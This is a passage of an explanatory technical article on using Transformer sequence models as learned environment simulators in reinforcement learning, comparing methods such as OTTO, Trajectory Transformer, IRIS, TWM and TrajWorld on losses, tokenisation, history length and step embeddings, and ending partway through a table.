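# Sequence models as environment simulators: predicting states and rewards from interaction histories, online and offline

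## What it means to simulate an environment with a sequence model

An environment simulator, often called a world model or a dynamics model, is a learned model that takes a system's past states and actions and predicts the next state and a reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the simulator replaces a real system such as a robot, a video game or the treatment of a patient. The agent can then practise without damaging equipment or harming anyone. Since 2021, researchers have often built these simulators from Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, and trained them on records of interaction much as language models are trained on text.

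*Recurrent Environment Simulators* (Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues, 2017) defines a simulator as a model that predicts the effects of future actions from the observations and actions so far. To predict more than one step ahead, the model usually takes its own prediction as the next input and predicts again. The resulting trajectory is called a roll-out, and its number of steps is the horizon. Because later predictions depend on earlier ones, small errors can grow over the roll-out, a problem called compounding error.

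### A robot on one leg

In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* environment, for example, a two-dimensional robot with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot has to hop forward. Hopper is itself a computer program that runs on the physics engine MuJoCo, but research on learned simulators treats it as the real environment, which the learned model has to imitate from data alone.

The *state* $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of eleven numbers: the height and angle of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. The *action* $a_t$ is a set of three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. A step lasts 0.008 seconds and earns a *reward*

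$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2 .$$

The 1 is a reward for staying upright, $v_t$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and the last term is a penalty for effort that never exceeds 0.003. The episode ends early if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards. At a steady 2.8 metres per second, a full episode has a return of about 3,800, the threshold score the Farama Foundation lists. A fall after 100 steps reduces the return to about 380. Most algorithms also apply a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so the agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps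 away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The factors alternate between the agent's part, $\pi$, and the environment's part, the *transition function* $T$, which gives the probability of each next state. An environment simulator replaces $T$, along with the reward rule, and leaves $\pi$ open. Nothing in $T$ refers to the policy. That is why a model learned from one policy's records might serve another policy at all. The trouble is that the records show $T$ only where one particular $\pi$ happened to exercise it.

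$T$ also does not depend on anything before $s_t$. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen et al., 2022) explains this *Markov property* as the current state and action determining what comes next, independently of the earlier history. Hopper nearly has this property because its state includes velocities. Without them, a robot moving up looks the same as a robot moving down in the same pose, and only earlier frames distinguish the two. Even the standard version omits some information, since it clips the velocities it reports to between −10 and 10. In such partially observable cases, a model can recover some of the missing information from a *history*, the last $L$ steps of states and actions.

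### Predicting the next item from earlier ones

A sequence model predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it. For text, the items are words or pieces of words. For Hopper, they are $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2$ and so on, and the model first converts each into a vector, or token. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses an operation called attention to combine information from different tokens. Models in the style of OpenAI's GPT use a version in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

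Three learned matrices turn each token into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A large product $q_i\cdot k_j$ means that token $j$ holds something relevant to position $i$. The exponentials (the "softmax") turn these scores into positive weights that add up to one, so that scores of 0, 1 and 2 become weights of roughly 9%, 24% and 67%. A Transformer runs several such operations side by side, stacks many layers of them, and reads its prediction off the last layer.

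The condition $j\le i$ makes the attention *causal*. In practice the network computes a score for every pair of tokens and then sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. For a simulator this mask is essential. The output at the token $a_t$ has to predict $s_{t+1}$, and during training $s_{t+1}$ is sitting right there in the recorded sequence. Without the mask the model could copy it and learn no physics. With the mask, a single pass over a recorded trajectory gives a fair prediction exercise at every step at once. The finished simulator then has the form

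$$s_{t+1}\sim p\,(s_{t+1}\mid s_{t-L+1},a_{t-L+1},\ldots,s_t,a_t).$$

This kind of training always gives the model the true earlier items, so it does not prepare the model for a roll-out, in which more and more of those items are the model's own predictions.

### Predicting the environment or predicting the agent

The same network trained on the same records can learn quite different things, depending on which tokens it has to predict. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style model to predict actions. Each step enters as three tokens: the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end), the state, and the action. To use the model, one sets a target return, say 3,800 on Hopper, and supplies the starting state. The model outputs an action, the real environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from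 the target before the next step. Chen and colleagues did not find that also predicting states or returns improved performance. In the formula for $p_\pi(\tau)$, their model replaces $\pi$, but something else must still supply $T$.

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, had their Trajectory Transformer predict everything. For each step, the training objective adds up three terms:

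$$\log P(s_t\mid\tau_{<t})+\log P(a_t\mid s_t,\tau_{<t})+\log P(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,\tau_{<t}),$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ stands for all earlier steps. The state and reward terms make a simulator. The action term imitates whoever collected the data. Joining them has a practical benefit, since roll-outs that draw their actions from the same model rarely stray into actions that the data lack. It also ties those roll-outs to the recorded behaviour. A pure simulator accepts any action from any policy, which makes it more useful for trying out new behaviour and also easier to push into regions where it is wrong.

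Surveys also distinguish modeling an environment from choosing actions in it. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Luo et al., 2023) lists model learning and sequential decision-making as separate uses of transformers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes action policies, predictive world models, and methods that learn the two jointly.

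### From recurrent networks to Transformers

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea of training a controller against a learned predictor to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1990. In 2017 Chiappa and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step, to make coherent predictions over hundreds of steps in ten Atari games, a car-racing game and 3D mazes. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside such a model. One network compressed the video frames of a shooting game, and a recurrent network predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The controller then survived for about 1,100 steps in the actual game, which counts as solved at 750. Transformers came into use in 2021, when Janner and colleagues reported that theirs was much more reliable over long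 horizons than conventional single-step models. Li and colleagues describe two successors from 2022, TransDreamer and IRIS, which are agents that learn inside Transformer simulators. By 2026 Transformer simulators were common enough for researchers to study the effect of their size. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) compared simulators of different sizes on fixed records from 26 Atari games, both with a separate model for each game and with one model for all of them.

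### Learning online and learning offline

In online learning, the agent acts in the real environment, updates its policy using the data it collects, and acts again with the new policy. In offline learning, it gets a fixed dataset and has no further contact with the environment until training ends. The policy, or mix of policies, that produced the dataset is called the *behaviour policy*. Offline learning suits cases such as medicine, where hospitals hold years of treatment records but Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let a half-trained policy treat patients.

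Online and offline settings place different demands on a simulator. For an online agent, real steps are scarce, so a simulator that turns each one into many steps of practice improves *sample efficiency*, meaning performance for a given number of real interactions. The simulator mostly needs to be accurate in the states the current policy visits. If it wrongly predicts that a violent lunge will carry the hopper forward, the agent will sooner or later try the lunge and fall over, and the fall will be added to the training data.

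In the offline setting, nobody can try an action in the real environment to check the simulator's prediction. The simulator must answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the record. A policy can beat the recorded behaviour only by departing from it, and each departure widens the *distribution shift*, the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those met in use. They quote a theorem about imitation that shows how errors can accumulate under this shift. A learner is given the correct action for every recorded state and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states of that kind. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If the learner can also visit states with its own policy and get correct actions there, the bound grows only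 as $H\varepsilon$. With $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first expression gives 1,000 mistakes, which is no guarantee over 1,000 steps, and the second gives one. The theorem is about policies and doesn't directly cover simulators, but the mechanism is relevant to both, because one error leads to an unfamiliar state where further errors are more likely.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues come close to saying that the simulator itself is a different kind of thing in online and offline settings in *Offline Trajectory Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (presented at KDD 2025, a data mining conference). Their method, OTTO, uses Transformer simulators to add long artificial trajectories to an offline dataset. They contrast it with three online systems, TransDreamer, IRIS and the later STORM, which they say mainly use Transformers to improve "sampling efficiency" and do not carry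 over directly to offline learning. OTTO aims instead at generalisation, and they call its problem "fundamentally different from that of online RL".

The contrast between sample efficiency and generalisation fairly describes what each group set out to do, but it is weaker as a claim about simulators. Sample efficiency is a score for an agent and generalisation is a property of a predictor, so the two are not alternatives. An online agent could hardly save real steps with a simulator that failed on everything outside its stored experience. The online and offline models also do much the same job, predicting the next state and reward from recorded steps. They clearly differ in who chose the data and in whether new data from the real environment ever corrects the mistakes. Those differences could be enough to matter. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025)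 found that, with a recurrent simulator, agents trained offline on an online agent's entire experience still did worse than the agent that had collected it.

### What "generalisation" can mean

A simulator may need to generalise to new states and actions, and in particular to new combinations of them. Suppose the Hopper data came from a competent policy that always corrected a forward tilt with the same torque. The data would then contain many forward tilts and many uses of the opposite torque, but never both at once. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark for world models, isolates this case by changing how states and actions combine while keeping the physical rules, and each individual state and action, within the training data. One of its base tasks is to push a block to a target position. In expert records of that task, being far from the block is strongly linked with moving towards it, so a model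 can learn the expert's habit instead of the physics.

To generalise to new policies, a simulator must be accurate over whole roll-outs. A new policy produces its own sequences, and for a model that takes a history as input, a window of 20 steps can be unfamiliar even when every state–action pair in it is common. Chiappa and colleagues tested their simulator separately on familiar and new policies. They had it predict 100 or 200 steps ahead using actions from held-out data, produced by the same game-playing agent as the training data, and then let a human play inside it.

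Optimising a policy inside a simulator tests the simulator more harshly than having a human play it, because optimisation rewards exploiting any error that raises the score. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their simulator on random play. When they removed almost all of its randomness, the simulated monsters stopped shooting fireballs. The controller survived an average of 2,086 out of 2,100 steps in the simulator but 193 in the actual game, compared with 210 for random actions. Adding randomness made the simulated game harder, and a controller that averaged 918 steps there averaged 1,092 in the actual game.

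In a new environment, the transition function itself changes. For example, the hopper may have a heavier torso, or the floor may be slippery. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review the related problem of how policies handle situations they never met in training. A simulator can predict correctly under new rules only if its input contains information about those rules. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) describes a simulator that takes a written manual for each game as part of its input. The simulator generated artificial trajectories for unfamiliar games, and further training on these improved the policy in two of the test settings.

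The contrast that Zhao and colleagues draw concerns new combinations of states and actions, and new policies. It doesn't cover new environments, because their experiments train and test on the same robots under the same physics. New policies arise constantly for online agents, since every policy update changes the behaviour that the simulator has to predict.

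## Turning an interaction history into a prediction of the next state

Zhao and colleagues set the length of the history in OTTO to $L=20$ steps, so the simulator's target is

$$p\,(s_{t+1}\mid s_{t-19},a_{t-19},\ldots,s_t,a_t).$$

Transformer simulators differ in how they split this history into tokens and in how they score wrong predictions. These choices determine how fast a simulator runs and whether it can represent more than one possible future.

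### From a recording to a loss

Suppose the dataset contains a long episode of Hopper. The training program picks a random stretch of 20 steps, $s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_{20},a_{20}$, and the next state, $s_{21}$. Learned matrices turn each state and each action into a token, a vector of 128 numbers in OTTO, and the program adds a learned vector for the step number. The 40 tokens then pass through the Transformer's layers (ten in OTTO), which produce one output vector per token.

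The model must predict $s_{t+1}$ from the output at $a_t$, because the causal mask hides that action from the output at $s_t$. TWM, the Atari simulator in *Transformer-Based World Models Are Happy with 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023), therefore uses the outputs at the action tokens and discards the others. A final layer turns the output vector into a predicted state $\hat s_{t+1}$. The 20 predictions in a stretch use histories of different lengths, from one step for $s_2$ to all 20 steps for $s_{21}$.

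OTTO trains on mean squared error. For the stretch above, that means minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SE}}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}\lVert\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

This sum combines squared errors measured in different units. On Hopper, a torso tilt error of 0.05 radians is a quarter of the tilt that ends the episode, yet it adds only 0.0025 to the sum. A joint velocity error of 0.5 adds 0.25, a hundred times as much. Rescaling every dimension to a similar spread before training removes most of the imbalance.

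Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, needs a fixed list of possible answers. The program therefore divides the range of each state dimension into $B$ bins, and the model gives every bin a probability. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, use this loss for their simulator, TrajWorld. Leaving out the reward, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{B}Q_{t+1,j,k}\,\log P_{t,j,k},$$

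where $P_{t,j,k}$ is the predicted probability that dimension $j$ of the next state falls into bin $k$, and $Q_{t+1,j,k}$ is 1 for the bin that holds the recorded value and 0 for the rest. A probability of 0.5 on the right bin costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Units no longer matter, but neither does distance: the loss is the same whether the misplaced probability lies in the neighbouring bin or at the far end of the range. The model can still learn the order of the bins from the data. When Yin and colleagues plotted TrajWorld's output weights, those of neighbouring bins lay close together.

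### Two possible futures

Imagine a ball that lands on the tip of a post and bounces off at 2 metres per second, to the left or to the right with equal probability. If the simulator predicts a velocity $m$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(m-2)^2+\tfrac12(m+2)^2=m^2+4,$$

which is smallest at $m=0$. The best possible model under this loss predicts a ball that sits still on the post, which never happens. Predicting +2 would be right half the time, but its expected loss is 8 instead of 4. In general, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

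With cross-entropy, the model can assign a probability of 0.5 to the bin around −2 and 0.5 to the bin around +2. The program then draws one of them at random, and the roll-out continues with a ball that has bounced. The random draw is essential because if TrajWorld instead returns the expected value over the bins, which it can also do, the result is about 0 and the ball is motionless again.

Squared error probably does little harm in OTTO's experiments. The physics of the simulated robots is deterministic and their states are almost complete, so there is usually only one next state to predict. OTTO also averages the predictions of four state models, but this doesn't fix the averaging that squared error causes when several next states are possible. Four well-trained models would all predict the motionless ball, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the outcome is certain.

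In Atari games, many more futures are possible from the same history. In *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) gave their simulator, IRIS, a single frame of the fighting game KungFuMaster with no enemy on the screen yet. IRIS generated different numbers and kinds of opponents in different roll-outs. A model trained on squared error would tend to average these possibilities into one blurred picture.

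### Four token layouts

OTTO uses one token for the whole state and one for the whole action, whatever their dimensions, so a single pass through the network predicts every number of the next state. This takes little computation, and one state model trains in about two hours on an ordinary graphics card. Zhao and colleagues also tried a single Transformer for both states and rewards, but it performed no better than separate ones.

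The Trajectory Transformer gives each number a token of its own. With $N$ state dimensions, $M$ action dimensions and a reward, a step takes $N+M+1$ tokens. The model predicts the next state one dimension at a time:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid\tau_{\le t})=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p\,(s^i_{t+1}\mid s^1_{t+1},\ldots,s^{i-1}_{t+1},\tau_{\le t}),$$

where $\tau_{\le t}$ stands for everything up to step $t$. The output at the last token of step $t$ gives the probabilities for the first dimension. The program draws a value and appends it to the sequence, and the output there gives the probabilities for the second dimension. Because each draw takes the earlier ones into account, the numbers fit together. If the torso has started to fall to the left, the knee moves accordingly. Many older simulators instead predict a separate bell curve for each dimension, which has only one peak and so cannot represent the bouncing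 ball either.

Janner and colleagues report that choosing a single action this way can take up to several seconds when the history is long, which is too slow to control most physical systems in real time. Binning also loses precision. If 100 equal bins cover velocities from −10 to 10, each is 0.2 wide, and the centre of the correct bin can differ from the true velocity by up to 0.1. *Quantile* bins each hold the same share of the training data, so they are narrow where data are plentiful. Janner and colleagues compared the two kinds on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The two kinds mostly scored similarly, but on one dataset from HalfCheetah, a running robot, equal bins scored 41 and quantile bins scored 95, because the velocities covered such a wide range that the equal bins were too coarse.

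Using one token per number is impractical for images, since a 64 by 64 pixel colour frame has 12,288 numbers. IRIS first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a frame and restore it. The encoder turns the frame into 16 vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned table of 512. The positions of these entries in the table are the tokens. The action adds one more token, so each step takes 17. The Transformer predicts the next frame one token at a time, as the Trajectory Transformer predicts a state. Its output at the action token gives the probabilities for the first image token. The program samples that token, feeds it back to get the probabilities for the next, and repeats this until it has all 16.

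The Transformer cannot predict details that the encoder drops. In the game Alien, frames reconstructed from 16 tokens each often lacked the player or showed the wrong colours. Using 64 tokens per frame fixed these errors, and the agent's scores rose in all three games that Micheli and colleagues tried. However, 20 steps then take 1,300 tokens instead of 340.

TWM compresses each image into 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The 32 variables hold 160 bits, close to the 144 bits in IRIS's 16 tokens, but TWM puts them all in a single token called a latent state. Each step has three tokens, for the latent state, the action and the reward. A history of $L$ steps has $3L-1$ tokens because the last reward is still to be predicted. TWM computes the probabilities for all 32 variables in one pass, then samples each variable independently.

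Drawing variables independently can mix up two futures. Suppose one variable encodes an enemy's head and another its legs, and the enemy is equally likely to enter from the left or the right. Half of the time, the head and legs would be on different sides. IRIS avoids this because its later draws depend on the earlier ones. TWM relies on its encoder to learn a code in which one variable encodes the side. A loss term that pulls the encoder's codes towards the Transformer's predictions should favour such codes, since they are easier to predict. In practice, three TWM roll-outs from the same KungFuMaster state produced distinct futures, one with a single opponent, one with two opponents, and one with an opponent of another type.

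Walker2D, a two-legged relative of Hopper, has a 17-dimensional state and a 6-dimensional action. With 20 steps of history, OTTO needs $2\times20=40$ tokens, and the Trajectory Transformer needs $(17+6+1)\times20=480$, or 500 if it also includes the return-to-go. IRIS and TWM work from images and choose among a few joystick moves, so Walker2D's dimensions don't affect their token counts. Their counts in the table below are for 20 steps of a game.

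| Simulator | Tokens per step | Tokens for 20 steps | Attention scores per head and layer | Passes per next state | Several possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTTO (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 1 | No, predicts the average |
| Trajectory Transformer (Janner and colleagues) | 24 | 480 | 230,400 | 17 | Yes, drawn one dimension at a time |
| IRIS (Micheli and colleagues) | 17 | 340 | 115,600 | 16 | Yes, drawn one image token at a time |
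| TWM (Robine and colleagues) | 3 | 59 | 3,481 | 1 | Yes, 32 variables drawn independently |

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so twelve times as many tokens mean 144 times as many scores. Roll-outs run much faster when the model stores earlier results instead of recomputing them. TWM uses a Transformer variant that does this and generates about 39,000 samples per second, compared with 19,900 for a standard Transformer.

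TrajWorld is a compromise for physical states. It keeps one token per number but arranges the tokens in a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each dimension. Attention runs down each column, from earlier steps to later ones, and then along each row. For Walker2D this takes $24\times20^2+20\times24^2=21{,}120$ attention scores instead of 230,400. The output in column $j$ at step $t$ predicts dimension $j$ at step $t+1$. This prediction can depend on $a_t$ because attention within a row has no causal mask.

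The grid saved less time in practice than these counts suggest. In Yin and colleagues' tests, 1.5 million training steps took 28 hours with the grid, 36 hours with a flat sequence, and only 1.5 hours with an ensemble of ordinary feedforward networks. The grid also predicts all dimensions in one pass. Yin and colleagues suspect that predicting them one after another lets errors build up within a single state, although sequential draws do help keep the dimensions consistent with each other.

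Bins also limit generalisation. TrajWorld's bins cover only the range of values in the training data, so a simulator trained on slow walkers cannot predict speeds above those in its data, whatever the policy does. Yin and colleagues suggest extending the bins beyond this range but leave that for future work. A model like OTTO's, which outputs numbers directly, has no such built-in limit, although its predictions outside the training range may be wrong.

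### What a longer history adds

If the state is Markov, nineteen of the twenty steps in OTTO's input are redundant in principle. Zhao and colleagues write that the environment responds only to the current state and action, but they include a longer history so that the model can learn from continuous interaction.

An interaction history helps predict the next state when the current observation leaves out relevant information. Even a full list of joint angles and velocities does not include friction. *Reliability-Guaranteed and Reward-Seeking Sequence Modeling for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a cleaning robot that moves a chair and partly blocks a passage. Some steps later, a simulator with no record of that action may predict that the robot can drive straight through the chair.

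Yin and colleagues measured how much history helps when the physics is hidden from the model. They trained TrajWorld on 60 versions of Pendulum, a task with a single swinging rod, with gravity between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. They tested it on five versions with weaker gravity, between 6.5 and 7.5. For Walker2D, they trained on 45 datasets in which the robot's mass, friction, damping and inertia varied, and tested on a separate dataset. They did not train the model further before the tests. The table gives the mean squared error of the model's predictions and of a baseline that copies the last state.

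| | Pendulum | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the last state | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ |
| TrajWorld without history | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ |
| TrajWorld with history | $2.9\times10^{-6}$ | $7.2\times10^{-4}$ |

History reduced the error by a factor of about six on Pendulum and three on Walker2D. On Pendulum, history can help by revealing the strength of gravity, $g$. Gravity changes the rod's speed in proportion to $g\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the rod's angle from the vertical. A model can therefore work out $g$ from two successive states and the torque between them, unless the rod is exactly vertical. From the latest state alone, it can't distinguish a gravity of 7 from a gravity of 10, and can at best rely on what was typical in training.

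Even without history, TrajWorld's error was almost 99% lower than the copying baseline's on Pendulum and 88% lower on Walker2D. Most of what happens in one short step follows from the current state and action. These figures cover only one step, and the remaining error could still matter in a long roll-out, because a wrong value for gravity pushes every prediction in a consistent direction.

A longer history can add almost nothing when the latest state hides nothing important. Janner and colleagues compared the Trajectory Transformer with a version that could attend to only one past step, using a simulated humanoid robot. They sampled 1,000 trajectories from each model and measured the probability these samples assigned at each step to the states in held-out real trajectories. The short-history version did about as well. They then hid each dimension of every state with 50% probability, and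 the longer history became more important. This makes sense because a given joint angle is missing from the latest state half of the time, but from all of the last five states only about 3% of the time.

The version of the Trajectory Transformer with almost no memory kept most of the model's advantage over conventional models in long roll-outs, which suggests that memory is not the main reason the Transformer is a better simulator. Janner and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the architecture and to predicting each state one dimension at a time.

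Their model made some use of the past even on Hopper, where the state is nearly complete. Some attention heads attended mostly to the immediately preceding step, while others attended to the same dimension at several earlier steps. One possible reason is that binning loses information by rounding values such as velocity, and several rounded values in a row can narrow down the real one.

On Atari, Robine and colleagues shortened TWM's history from 16 steps to 4, and the agent's scores fell in the four games they tested. Missing velocity information can't fully explain the drop, because each real image that TWM encodes is a stack of four frames and already shows movement. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, a car that hits the player knocks it back even while the joystick points up. At such a moment, TWM's attention to past states and rewards was higher than usual, which is a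 clue to what else the current image doesn't show. The test is limited as evidence about prediction because it measured the agent's score instead of the simulator's error, and because shortening the history also shortened the simulator's training sequences.

None of these experiments found that a longer history made a simulator's predictions worse. However, when Robine and colleagues gave the policy the Transformer's summary of the history as well as the current latent state, the final scores in four games were equal or lower. They suspect that the policy couldn't adapt fast enough to a summary that kept changing during training.

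He et al. attribute the weaknesses of four earlier methods on food-delivery data to missing history, since earlier orders affect which order a rider should get next. They used each method to add artificial data, trained a scheduling policy on the result, and checked how often its choices matched the recorded ones. The platform required agreement between 65% and 90%. The policy trained with their own Transformer, RT, stayed in that range however many orders a rider took at once, but so did the policy trained on the original data alone. The policies trained with the four other methods each left the range at least once. RT also differs from those methods in ways besides its use of history. It generates trajectories backwards, from later states to earlier ones, so it bases each prediction on what happened afterwards. The delivery experiment therefore doesn't test the problem of the moved chair.

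A longer history also brings a risk in roll-outs. With a window of 20 steps, OTTO bases its 21st prediction and all later ones only on states that the simulator has generated. Robine and colleagues argue that direct access to several earlier states can make a model more robust, because the model can more easily ignore one bad prediction among them. That is plausible for an isolated error, but less so for a gradual drift that affects the whole window. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison of history lengths, but since OTTO's robots have nearly complete states, the humanoid result suggests that a much shorter window might work almost as well.

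## Learned step embeddings: telling the model how far the episode has run

OTTO's simulator takes the last 20 steps as input, which do not show whether the episode has just begun or is nearly over. Zhao and colleagues therefore also give it the step number, encoded as a learned vector called a step embedding. Chen and colleagues had already used step embeddings in Decision Transformer, where they help a policy choose actions, but it is less clear whether they help a simulator predict the next state.

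### One vector for each step number

Attention on its own ignores token order. Its weights depend on the contents of the tokens, so swapping two earlier states leaves the first layer's output at the current token unchanged. The causal mask gives deeper layers some information about order, because each earlier token has combined with a different set of predecessors in the layers below. Most Transformers also add explicit position information.

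In Decision Transformer the marker comes from a table $E$ with one row for each step number. For a state and an action at step $t$, the tokens are

$$x^s_t=W_s s_t+b_s+e_t,\qquad x^a_t=W_a a_t+b_a+e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is row $t$ of the table. Both tokens get the same $e_t$, and the separate matrices $W_s$ and $W_a$ keep states and actions apart. (Decision Transformer also adds $e_t$ to the return-to-go token, which OTTO's simulator doesn't have.) The rows start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. A window from step 801 to step 820 uses only rows 801 to 820, so its prediction errors adjust no other rows.

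The table holds $T\times d$ numbers, where $T$ is the largest step number and $d$ is the width of a token. Hopper's episodes last up to 1,000 steps and OTTO's tokens are 128 wide, so the table holds 128,000 numbers. A standard ten-layer GPT of that width has roughly two million weights, so the table adds about 6%.

To see how attention can use these vectors, write $u_i$ for a token's content, $e_i$ for the embedding of its step, and $A$ for the product of the query and key matrices. The score between two tokens splits into four terms:

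$$(u_i+e_i)^\top A\,(u_j+e_j)=u_i^\top A u_j+u_i^\top A e_j+e_i^\top A u_j+e_i^\top A e_j .$$

The last term depends only on the two step numbers, so an attention head can use it to pick out the preceding step. But nothing in the table marks row 799 as the neighbour of row 800, so the model has to learn from data that they are adjacent, and do so separately for every other pair of neighbouring rows.

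### Marking order without a clock

A position embedding numbers the places in the window instead. Steps 801 to 820 get vectors 1 to 20, just as steps 1 to 20 do. The table shrinks to $20\times128=2{,}560$ numbers, every training window trains all of them, and "one step earlier" means the same thing throughout the episode, but the model can no longer distinguish step 50 from step 850. Papers use "positional embedding" for both kinds of table, so their results are easy to misread.

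Relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens. In simplified form, the attention score becomes $q_i\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot r_{i-j}$, with one vector $r$ for each distance. TWM's Transformer variant, Transformer-XL, uses relative encodings because it reuses stored results. A stored token's position in the window changes as the window moves, but its distance from any other token can be recomputed each time. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022), whose model predicts outcomes under different treatments, also uses relative encodings instead of a learned table. It clips the distances, so all those beyond a limit share one vector.

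Rotary encodings need no table. They rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, and the rotations partly cancel in the product:

$$(R(i)\,q)\cdot(R(j)\,k)=q\cdot R(j-i)\,k .$$

The simulator in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), built for the survival game Craftax, uses rotary encodings with a window of 20 steps. These encodings capture only the distance between two positions, so adding 800 to both does not affect the attention scores.

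*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes a video simulator for testing robot policies that restarts its rotary positions at zero in every window. The stated aim is to keep long roll-outs within the range of positions seen in training. Shifting every token's position by the same amount does not change rotary attention, so the restart should matter only where distances between tokens would otherwise grow, for instance between the current frames and a much older frame kept in memory. The final evaluation tests the model's memory separately but not the restart.

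It is also possible to compute a step embedding from a formula instead of looking it up. The original Transformer used sines and cosines of different frequencies:

$$e_{t,2j}=\sin\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2j/d}}\right),\qquad e_{t,2j+1}=\cos\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2j/d}}\right).$$

This has no learned parameters, gives neighbouring steps similar vectors, and produces a vector for step 1,001 even if every training episode stopped at 1,000. The model may still handle that vector badly because it never appeared in training.

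| Encoding | Depends on | Tells step 50 from step 850 | At a step beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned step table | Step in the episode | Yes | No trained vector |
| Sines and cosines of the step | Step in the episode | Yes | A vector the model has never met |
| Learned position table | Place in the window | No | Same vectors as before |
| Relative or rotary | Distance between tokens | No | Same distances as before |

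### When the step number helps to predict the next state

In a Markov environment whose rules don't change over time,

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Hopper's physics is the same at step 10 and at step 900, so the best possible simulator would ignore $t$ except when predicting the time limit. The robot's eleven state numbers don't distinguish step 999 from step 500, so a model that has to predict the cut-off at step 1,000 needs information about the step number.

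The step number also matters if the environment's rules change during an episode. Suppose Hopper's motors weakened steadily and had lost half their strength by step 1,000. At step 800, a torque command of 1 would produce a torque of 0.6, and a simulator without the step number could not determine that from the current state alone. It could infer it from the history, though, as TrajWorld can infer gravity on Pendulum. The step number helps most when the history window is too short to include the evidence. If a traffic light changes every 60 steps, about two thirds of all 20-step windows contain no change, and the model can't predict from them when the next one is due. Adding the step number solves this if every episode starts at the same point in the light's cycle, but doesn't help if the starting point is random.

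Hidden state can make the step number informative in a less reliable way. Craftax rewards each achievement only the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. A 20-step window often won't show whether the player has already unlocked it, though late in the episode they probably have. That probability depends on the player, so a simulator trained on fast players would misjudge it for a slow one, even though the rules are the same.

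### Few late examples, all from good policies

Suppose a Hopper dataset has 1,000 episodes. A poor policy falls at step 100 in 600 of them, a mediocre policy falls at step 300 in another 300, and a good policy lasts all 1,000 steps in the remaining 100. The resulting 250,000 recorded steps are spread over the rows of the table as follows.

| Rows | Recorded steps per row | Share from the good policy |
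|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 101–300 | 400 | 25% |
| 301–1,000 | 100 | 100% |

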